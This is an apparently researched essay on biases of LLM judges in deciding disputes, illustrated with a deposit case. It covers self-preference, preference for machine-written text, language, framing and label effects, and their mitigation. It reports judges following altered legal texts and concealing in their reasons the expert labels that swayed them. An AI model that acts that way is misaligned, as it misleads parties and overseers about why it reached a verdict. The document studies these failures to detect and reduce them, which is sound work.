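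Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found a different weakness in how models answer questions on European Union law. When they altered the legal texts supplied with a question, models tended to follow the false version rather than their prior knowledge, and larger models did so more. The two findings are compatible because Khurana and colleagues added only an author, a publication and a year, whereas Molfetta and colleagues changed what the source said. A landlord who misquotes a clause may therefore influence a model more than one who only cites it.

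LLM judges can also favor answers that cite more varied sources. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four LLM judges chose answers with more diverse citations 5.2 to 7.5 points more often, a stronger preference than people showed. The number of citations had mixed effects.

A judge's explanation may not reveal these influences. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. It makes sense to remove job titles and letterheads unless they bear on a disputed point, and to check each citation against the cited document. For example, if the landlord says a clause requires professional cleaning, the judge should be given the text of that clause.

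Confident wording is harder to treat as mere style, because a party's certainty can be evidence. If the tenant writes "I think the stain was there", the judge should know that the tenant isn't sure. Still, in *Style over Substance?* (2026), models reviewing research papers scored confident versions higher than hesitant ones. Yin, Wu and colleagues found that assertive wording rarely got a wrong answer accepted, with accuracy between 92.4% and 99.0%.

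### Language and second-language writing

If the tenant writes in Spanish and the landlord in English, the judge may prefer one submission because of its language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language.

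The measure of preference for English was the judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English, minus its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. A judge that scored 85% in the first case and 75% in the second, for example, would have a preference of 10 percentage points.

Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English, as Aya-Expanse-32B almost always did, while others switched to favouring the other language, as M-Prometheus-14B almost always did. The language of the answers mattered more than that of the question, so translating the instructions alone is unlikely to fix the problem. A text's familiarity to the model explained only part of the preference.

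Scoring texts separately can reverse the direction of the bias. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges gave identical content higher marks in Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian, French or Spanish, with a spread of about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. A tester therefore can't assume the English-speaking party has the advantage.

Translating both submissions into one language removes the difference in language between them, but the choice of language still affects how accurately a model judges them. When both answers were in the same language, the judges Zhou and colleagues tested were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The party whose submission needs translating should be able to check the translation, ideally with someone who speaks both languages.

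Evidence on second-language writing is mixed. *Style over Substance?* found that native and non-native versions of research papers received almost the same scores. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), however, all six models rated non-native writing lower without any information about the writer. The Japanese study asked for impressions of the writing and the writer, such as fluency and competence, while *Style over Substance?* asked for a review of research. It may therefore be safer to ask a judge to decide a factual issue than to rate the texts, though the studies also differed in language and material, which could also explain the results.

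### Who writes the weaker submission

Many litigants have no lawyer, and they are the most exposed to these biases. Lou and Shin (2026) cite estimates in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one self-represented party. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

Lou and Shin also describe an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022), in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock online court portal. The lay drafters reported legally relevant details less effectively, and sometimes included them without a clear purpose or in a confusing way. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower overall, although there were outliers in both directions.

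The difference was partly in substance, which changing the style can't fix. Suppose the tenant has a photograph of the carpet from moving day but doesn't think to mention it. If a model rewrites the submission without adding facts, the text will be clearer but still omit the photograph. It would help more to ask both parties the same questions before judging, such as whether they have photographs or messages from the start of the tenancy.

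Chatbots now let people without lawyers produce more polished documents, but this does not seem to improve their results in court. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied US federal complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain statutory cases. He flagged complaints as likely to involve AI if they had unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and many words common in AI writing.

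Among complaints written without a court template after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the rest. But courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance because there were only 47 flagged judgments.

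These figures suggest that extra citations did little to persuade human judges. A model that rewards citations could respond differently to the same complaints, which would give an advantage to whichever party used a chatbot. The figures don't show that AI help harms a case, because the method also flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT existed, and people with weak claims or no experience may be more likely to use a chatbot.

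### Rewriting both submissions in one style

If style affects the verdict, an obvious fix is to have a model rewrite both submissions in the same plain style. Priest tested this on 500 of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of each complaint in neutral, polite English, with events in chronological order, and then GPT-4o-mini and Jev decided the remedy again.

The table shows the gaps on a scale where 0 is no action, 1 is a correction without payment and 2 is compensation. A positive number means the first group named fared better.

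| Decision system and groups compared | Original style | Standard style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college and high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high and low social status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, old and young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college and high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

Standardising reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%. The reductions were smaller when measured by who received compensation. The education gap fell by about 78%, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the status gap fell by about 48%, from 0.80 to 0.42. A later check on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the effect.

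For Jev, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, giving younger and less educated styles a small advantage. A rewriting method that makes one judge fairer can therefore bias another.

Standardising the style of complaints did not clearly make individual decisions more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini judged each complaint in three standard styles and took a majority vote, two original versions of the same complaint still led to different compensation decisions 3.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% without standardising. That difference could be due to chance. The systems remained almost as sensitive to the facts as before.

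#### Checking that the meaning survived

Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. At least one of them flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 6.5% of the standardised complaints. If that rate applied independently to each submission, a dispute with two submissions would have about a 13% chance of at least one such warning. The two models often disagreed on the 36-style rewrites, so a warning is a reason to check the rewrite but doesn't prove an error.

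For a real dispute, the check could have three stages:

1. A program compares every amount, date and name. This is cheap but won't find many problems. In Priest's 36-style rewrites, dollar amounts differed in only 0.3% of texts and years in 1.0%.
2. A model that did not do the rewriting lists every other factual difference. It should look for changes in who did what, the order of events, whether something happened, how certain the writer is and what the writer wants, as well as anything added or left out.
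3. Each party compares the rewrite with the original and corrects it. Only the tenant knows whether "I'm fairly sure the stain was there" expressed real doubt or was just a polite way of speaking.

Both auditors caught at least 98% of the changes that Priest made on purpose, but those changes were large. It is less certain that the auditors would catch a small change, such as a missing "fairly".

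#### The rewriting model's own slant

A rewrite can preserve every fact and still favour one party. The standardised complaints were more formal and less emotional than the originals, and kept some of their differences in vocabulary. The landlord's formal submission might barely change, while the tenant's loses most of its voice. Priest also warns that removing signs of distress can hide a complainant's vulnerability, and recommends keeping the original for the record and for any human review.

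The choice of rewriting model accounted for nearly half of the variation in Jev's decisions on the 36 styles. If the same model rewrites and judges, the judge may also favour phrasing that resembles its own.

Rewriting is therefore safer as a test than as a replacement for the submissions. Two different models can each rewrite both submissions, and the judge can then decide the dispute from the originals and from each set of rewrites, several times in each order. If the rewrites preserve the facts, and the landlord wins with the originals but loses with both sets of rewrites, the landlord's style probably helped. If the two sets of rewrites produce different winners, the result depends on wording that should not matter, and a person should decide the dispute from the original submissions.

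## Choosing a judge when a submission may be machine-written

Suppose the landlord gave a chatbot the lease, the checklist and the invoice and asked it to write the submission, while the tenant wrote 300 words without help. If the same model then judges the dispute, the tenant may suspect that the landlord has an unfair advantage. Some of it could come from formatting and polish, which influence judges whoever wrote the text. There are three further possibilities:

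- The judge favours text from its own model or model family beyond what quality explains, which researchers call self-preference.
- The judge favours machine-written text in general, whichever model wrote it. This is known as AI–AI bias.
- The chatbot wrote a better submission, and a careful human reader would prefer it too.

Using a different model from the one that wrote the submission would remove self-preference, but the new judge might still prefer machine-written text in general. If it prefers the submission because the submission is better, it isn't biased, though the tenant may still object that only one party had help.

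### Telling the explanations apart

The verdicts of a single judge aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the landlord's own draft wins half the time with every reader. Model A then rewrites it, and the new version wins 60% of the time when model A judges. The table shows how often the rewrite would win with another model, B, and with human readers if each explanation alone were true.

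| Reason for the gain | Model A judges | Model B judges | People judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A favours its own text | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Models favour machine-written text | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| The rewrite is better | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Some models also write better than others, and some judges rate machine-written text more favorably than others do. Researchers can account for both differences by having several models write texts and every model judge all of them. The own-model premium is the average success of texts with the model that wrote them, minus their average success with the other models. Each model counts equally as a writer and as a judge in both averages, so a strong writer or a favorable judge doesn't distort the difference.

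### Recognition and familiarity

One of two early explanations for self-preference is that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

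The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own text, in a roughly linear relationship. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead, which they measured with perplexity. When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is

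exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token in a text a probability of ½, and 4 if it gives each one ¼. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to generate tokens it gives a high probability.

A bias toward text the judge recognizes as its own would help only a party who drafted with the judge's model, while a bias toward familiar text would help anyone whose prose is predictable to the judge, including a person who happens to write that way.

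Wataoka and colleagues compared eight judges' choices with the human votes in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of those judges. Four of the six favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, about equally whether or not the answers were their own. GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, was not among the six, so the evidence for the familiarity explanation does not cover it.

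### Is it self-preference or poor judgment?

A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to see why its answer is wrong, so it could vote for that answer even if it has no bias towards its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the better answer the same.

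On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62% of its vote. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference is evidence of self-preference. For Llama 3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, controlling for the vote given to other models' wrong answers explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

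The control even reversed the result for the news summaries. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. This is a serious problem for the recognition explanation, although the comparison relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended questions. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models, then paired answers that scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written both.

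LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of about +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against 42.2%, for a score of −0.23. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine had negative scores and three were close to zero.

The method counts only choices that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so a judge could score below zero either because it preferred the other answer or because its verdicts flipped more often when its own answer was in the pair. Still, these results give a landlord little reason to assume that drafting with the judge's model will help.

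### A shared preference for machine-written text

Yang and colleagues compared only machine-written answers, so their test can't show how a judge would treat the tenant's unaided submission. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine writing directly. The team collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote their own versions. The same five models then saw one human and one machine description of the same item, in both orders, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

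Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version.

| Item described | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
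| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People also leaned towards GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference for them. That explanation fits the product descriptions poorly, because people mostly chose the human-written ones while models overwhelmingly chose GPT-4's.

The human baseline is weak, however, because only six people judged each type of item. The film summaries are also a poor test of writing alone, because the models received only each film's title and year, and their summaries may have included different plot details from the human ones.

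In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment to test whether each model favoured its own writing more than other models did. Machine-written product descriptions won 78.8% of the time when the model that wrote them judged and 77.5% when another model did, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and +5.4 for films. The combined estimate for all three was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.6.

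To test whether chance could produce this result, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of these arrangements (about 14%), the combined premium was at least as large as the real one. The experiment would have had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so a large effect is unlikely in these models, but a premium of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

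By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. Switching between these judges would have left most of GPT-4's advantage in place.

Order bias could have made Llama 3.1 70B seem less inclined to choose its own product descriptions than it was. It chose them only 63% of the time, but order alone decided 72% of those comparisons. In the rest, it chose them 83% of the time, about two percentage points more than it chose other models' descriptions.

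Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to the company's business. The counts are public, so the calculation is easy to check. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, which is a bigger limitation.

### Evidence that the judge's family still matters

The judge model's family may matter more when both parties use chatbots. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, and no judge assessed its own text.

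Their analysis shows how easily a strong writer can make a judge look biased. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Yet the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.4 points less. Only Qwen seems biased in this second comparison because the other judges also gave Qwen's answers more support and Yi's less.

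The algebra shows why the two comparisons differ. Let the support from judge j for family c be

½ + b_c + g_jc

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and g_jc is judge j's particular leaning towards them. The b values sum to zero across the four families, and so do the g values for each judge and for each family. The other three families' b values therefore average −b/3, and the other g values in either comparison average −g/3.

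Comparing Qwen's answers with the other families' answers under the Qwen judge gives (4/3)(b + g), where b is the strength of Qwen's answers. Comparing the Qwen judge with the other judges on Qwen's answers gives (4/3)g, because b is the same for every judge and cancels out.

With this correction, all four families had a same-family advantage, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, versus about 4 for text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

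These results are compatible with Żatuchin's. Awuni and colleagues compared machine-written answers with each other, while Laurito and colleagues always compared a machine-written text with a human one. A general preference for machine writing could determine most choices between human and machine texts, while model family could still matter when both texts come from machines. Laurito and colleagues also tested only one pair of models from the same company, which is too few to estimate a family effect.

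Research on hiring suggests that models' preference for their own output may not be negligible. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models that screen résumés applicants may have refined with AI. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) reports a bias of 68% to 88% against human-written résumés. That bias could reflect self-preference or a general preference for machine writing, but the abstract also reports that models preferred their own résumés to those of other models, even with content quality controlled. According to Żatuchin's review, the effect varies between models and is strongest in a few of the most advanced ones.

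A party might also gain an advantage if the model judging its argument also wrote it. Żatuchin reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Models favoured their own passages by about 15 points more than they favoured other models' passages. But a model's passage restates the answer that model would give anyway, so the models may have favoured their own passages for the content rather than the prose.

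In the deposit dispute, the landlord could ask the judge's model whether the marks on the walls count as ordinary wear and use its reasoning in the submission. The model might then favor that reasoning even if the landlord reworded it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the main risk to a tenant who writes unaided is a judge's broad preference for machine-written text. Some of that text's advantage comes from better writing. The size of any extra preference for text from the judge's own model or family is still disputed and may depend on the model. These experiments did not test how a judge decides a dispute between a party with a chatbot and a party without one.

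### What happens when the judge knows who wrote a text

A judge may also react to a statement about who wrote the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in prose by having ten models choose story elements instead of writing. Each model picked 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200, and the models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

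Without labels, the models showed no overall self-preference once the researchers had accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Each model had recognisable habits of selection, so this result is some evidence against familiarity as a general cause. But it is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, because the sentences themselves came from the fixed list.

The researchers then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. All ten judges rated selections higher under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its ratings for selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its ratings for those labeled as another model's.

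In another test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings. Whether a label raises or lowers ratings can therefore depend on what the judge assesses.

Neither test compared a "human" label with an "AI" label. Chae and colleagues describe earlier research in which judges most favoured text labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and lastly an unknown author's. Telling the judge that the landlord used AI and the tenant did not could therefore add a bias in the tenant's favour, with no reason to expect it to cancel the old one exactly.

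### Changing the judge or using a panel

Choosing a judge from a different model family is sensible if the parties disclose which chatbots they used. This should remove most of any advantage a judge gives to text from its own family, and the judge is less likely to have generated one party's reasoning. But it can't remove a preference that both families share.

Suppose the landlord and the tenant have equally strong cases. Machine drafting adds 20 percentage points to the landlord's chance of winning with any model judge, and four more if the judge is the model that drafted the text. The landlord would win 74% of the time with the drafting model as judge and 70% with any other model. The landlord's chance would average 70.8% across a panel of five models that included the drafting model.

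A majority vote could make the problem worse. If each of five judges had a 70% chance of choosing the landlord and decided independently, the majority would choose the landlord 84% of the time. If the judges always agreed, the figure would stay at 70%. Judges on real panels often make the same mistakes, so the figure would probably fall between the two.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving each judge in a panel an equal share of the work cancels the judges' average differences from one another, but does not remove any bias the whole panel shares.

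A panel is still useful when one judge's scores are out of line with the others'. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B rated its own answers joint first among five models, while the panel as a whole ranked them last. Qwen's average scores for the five models were only 0.15 points apart on a ten-point scale. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four model families equally. Whoever runs the process should therefore choose the panel before reading the submissions.

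Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight when a text is unusually predictable to it. This could help if the landlord's prose is unusually predictable to only one model on the panel, but not if it is to all of them. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Picking a judge with a low self-preference score has similar limits. Yang and colleagues scored DeepSeek-V3-0324 at +0.02 but the later DeepSeek-V3.2 at +0.23, so a low score for one version may not apply to the next. Even a score of zero wouldn't show that a judge treats human and machine writing equally, because all the answers in the test came from models.

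Changing the judge's instructions may help a little. When Yang and colleagues had the four judges with the strongest self-preference choose between two answers on five separate criteria, the judges' self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. Nobody has tested whether this change also reduces a preference for machine-written submissions.

### Hiding authorship or giving both parties the same help

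Hiding who wrote each submission takes little effort and prevents the label effect. The person running the process can remove phrases such as "drafted with ChatGPT" and start the judge in a new session without access to either party's earlier conversations.

The writing style remains after labels are removed, and models may respond to it whether or not they recognise the author. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Having a model rewrite both submissions also makes both machine-written, which may reduce the tenant's disadvantage. Each party would still need to approve the new version.

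A more direct way to deal with models' shared preference for machine writing is to offer both parties the same drafting help before they file. Laurito and colleagues warn that this bias could act as a "gate tax" on people who can't or won't pay for a good chatbot. A free drafting tool would remove that cost. If both parties use the same model, any extra preference the judge has for that model's writing should apply to both submissions. If they use different chatbots, the judge could again favour a submission written with a model from its own family.

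The tool should ask both parties the same questions and add no facts or legal arguments of its own. Otherwise, the party who is better at prompting could still gain an advantage, and the judge might be assessing a model's theory of the case. The tenant should be free to decline, but should know that an unaided submission may be at a disadvantage.

Once both submissions are in, a model can redraft the tenant's 300 words, without adding anything, for the tenant to approve. The judge then compares the original and the redraft with the landlord's unchanged submission, several times in both orders. If the tenant wins much more often with the redraft, the original verdict depended partly on who had drafting help. Repeating the comparison with a judge from another model family would show whether changing the judge makes a difference in that dispute.

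## Wording the facts and the question

Even if the tenant and the landlord had the same drafting help, someone would still have to choose how to word the facts and the question the judge must decide. A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by wording the same facts or the same question differently. Researchers have found large framing effects in some tests and almost none in others, and the task seems to matter as much as the model.

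Framing can enter a dispute at three points. The first is a party's own account. The tenant may write "I saw the stain the day I moved in", and the landlord "the Tenant returned a ruined carpet". The second is a statement of the facts by someone else, meant to be neutral. "The tenant left a stained carpet" suggests the tenant is responsible, while "the parties disagree about when the stain appeared" leaves that open. The third is the question put to the model. "Did the tenant cause the damage?" directs attention to the tenant's conduct, and "Has the landlord shown damage?" directs it to the landlord's evidence.

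Those two questions also differ in law. Suppose the evidence about the stain is evenly balanced. The right answer to the first question is then that nobody knows. If the second means damage that the tenant must pay for, its right answer is no, because the landlord has the burden of proof. A judge that gives both answers is consistent. As *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out, different answers to two paraphrases are not a failure if a reader could legitimately understand them differently. A tester should check whether two wordings would have the same answer whatever the evidence showed. If they wouldn't, choosing between them is a legal decision.

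### Who tells the story

The largest test of narrator perspective is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged every version, and could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict.

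| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove one sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant detail | 8.1% |
| Say that other people support the narrator | 9.1% |
| Add that the narrator feels at fault | 10.5% |
| Say that the other party has behaved this way before | 10.6% |
| Assert that the narrator did nothing wrong | 11.0% |
| Say that other people blame the narrator | 11.6% |
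| Admit that the narrator has reacted this way before | 12.1% |
| Retell in the first person without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |

The three trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, the six persuasive ones 10.8% and the two changes of viewpoint 24.3%. When each model judged the same unedited post three times, at least one verdict differed in 3.9% (GPT-4.1) to 13.4% (DeepSeek V3) of cases. Random variation could therefore explain most of the effect of the trivial edits, but not the effect of changing the viewpoint. Across all eleven edits, 58% of the changed verdicts moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. The rest changed only how the blame was shared.

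The first-person retelling kept the "I" and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, so the whole 27.3% should not be attributed to the switch from "I" to "the main person". Both retellings removed the forum's language, and the judges received instructions suited to each format, so much of the effect may come from turning a forum post into a formal ethical question. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how deliberate an action seems.

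The changes of viewpoint tended to move verdicts from blaming one person to blaming both or neither, which is different from siding with whoever tells the story. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested for that kind of siding in newer models. They compared verdicts on first-person posts with verdicts on neutral third-person versions. A pair scored 1 if the third-person version put more fault on the narrator, 0 if it put less, and ½ if there was no difference. If u is the share of pairs with more fault and d the share with less, the average score is

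u + (1 − u − d)/2 = ½ + (u − d)/2

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so u exceeded d by 12 percentage points, a modest lean towards the narrator.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this score, as they can in the first-slot rate. So although the three newer models show little overall bias toward the narrator, their individual verdicts may still depend on viewpoint. On every post used, the forum's top comment had blamed the poster.

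An older and much smaller study suggests the opposite. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about ambiguous social situations. The models adopted the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 replies to first-person accounts, compared with 7 of 36 for third-person accounts. That gap could be due to chance, and a single researcher coded the replies. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the uncertainty open, which is more worrying for disputes. Such a model might say when the stain appeared because someone asked, even though the evidence doesn't settle it.

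Both parties to a dispute are narrators, so any bias toward the narrator should partly cancel if both write as "I". It may not cancel if the tenant writes "I" and the landlord writes "the Tenant". None of these experiments gave a judge two rival accounts of the same events.

### Protesting innocence

Adding a claim of innocence to a post increased the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk a girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally gave a verdict of no one at fault. When the edit replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four verdicts blamed the narrator.

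Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility. But the edit also removed the narrator's self-questioning from the tea post and a sentence of regret from another, so the models may have reacted to the missing doubt as much as to the claim of innocence. The effect may also be weaker in a dispute, where a party is expected to deny fault, though *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that defendants' statements can help or hurt them with simulated jurors. The tenant probably loses nothing by replacing "I did nothing wrong" with "the stain was there when I moved in", which at least gives the judge a fact to check.

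Verdicts of "no one at fault" changed most easily. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate as 54.0% in their main results and 30.2% beside the tea example. The lower figure looks more plausible, because the rates in the main results don't fit the reported overall rate of 12.4%. According to those results, "other party at fault" verdicts, which made up 55.6% of the originals, changed 8.9% of the time, and every other kind changed at least 29.8% of the time. That implies an overall rate of at least 18%. The main results may therefore overstate how often "no one at fault" verdicts changed, but the paper ranks them as the most easily changed in both places.

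Editing had the most effect in cases where a model's verdict already varied between identical runs. In the fitted curves, the chance that an edit changed the verdict was 15% to 25% for a case with steady verdicts and 35% to 55% for an unsteady one. Order also had its largest effects in uncertain cases. In the deposit dispute, a finding that neither side has proved its account of the stain is probably the easiest to overturn by changing the wording, and it may also be the correct finding.

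### Retelling a legal case without changing the facts

A neutral-sounding summary can favour one side through emphasis alone. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite moral, medical, legal and workplace or family dilemmas without changing the facts. One kind of rewrite emphasised one value, such as protecting others or free expression, without naming it. In the deposit dispute, one version might dwell on the tenant's need for money to secure the next home, and another on the owner's right to get the property back in good condition.

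In US Supreme Court cases, this shift in emphasis changed the chosen winner in 39.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 49.2% (Qwen2.5-7B) of them. Ordinary paraphrases changed it in 18.5% to 25%. Describing the options in terms of immediate or long-term consequences changed it in 23% to 27%, only slightly more than the matching paraphrases did. More vivid wording changed it in 8% to 10%, no more than paraphrasing did overall.

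These figures are closer to a worst case than to what an honest summariser would cause, because the researchers first recorded which side the model preferred and then slanted the story towards the other. The main tests also used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. The rewrites didn't always preserve every fact. A GPT-4.1-mini checker gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for factual integrity, and the pass mark of 3 allowed one or two added or missing peripheral details. Still, slanted rewrites swayed the models much more than paraphrases did, which suggests that emphasis can affect their judgements even when a fact check finds little wrong.

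### Gains and losses

The oldest framing experiment describes one outcome as either a gain or a loss. A programme that saves 200 of 600 people for certain also lets 400 die for certain. People tend to choose it over a gamble when they read that 200 will be saved, but prefer the gamble when they read that 400 will die. A settlement in which the landlord returns $1,000 of the $1,800 can likewise be described as the tenant "recovering $1,000" or "giving up $800".

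*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses this kind of test with scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In some runs, the model could first read two, three or four of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

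| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

More information usually reduced the effect but seldom removed it. The researchers had decided to treat a gap as small only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points of zero, and two of the 18 results with cards met this criterion.

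Even the reduction is weak evidence that information protects a judge from framing. Most details on the cards counted against the gamble. Under gain wording the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time, so the cards could raise that share much less than they could under loss wording. They could therefore have narrowed the gap simply by making the safe option more attractive.

Advice also changes when the same odds are worded as a gain or a loss. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and legal or consumer rights, one giving the chance of success and the other the matching chance of failure. Across seven models, the answer ("yes", "no" or "uncertain") differed between versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 changed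 its answer in 33.4%.

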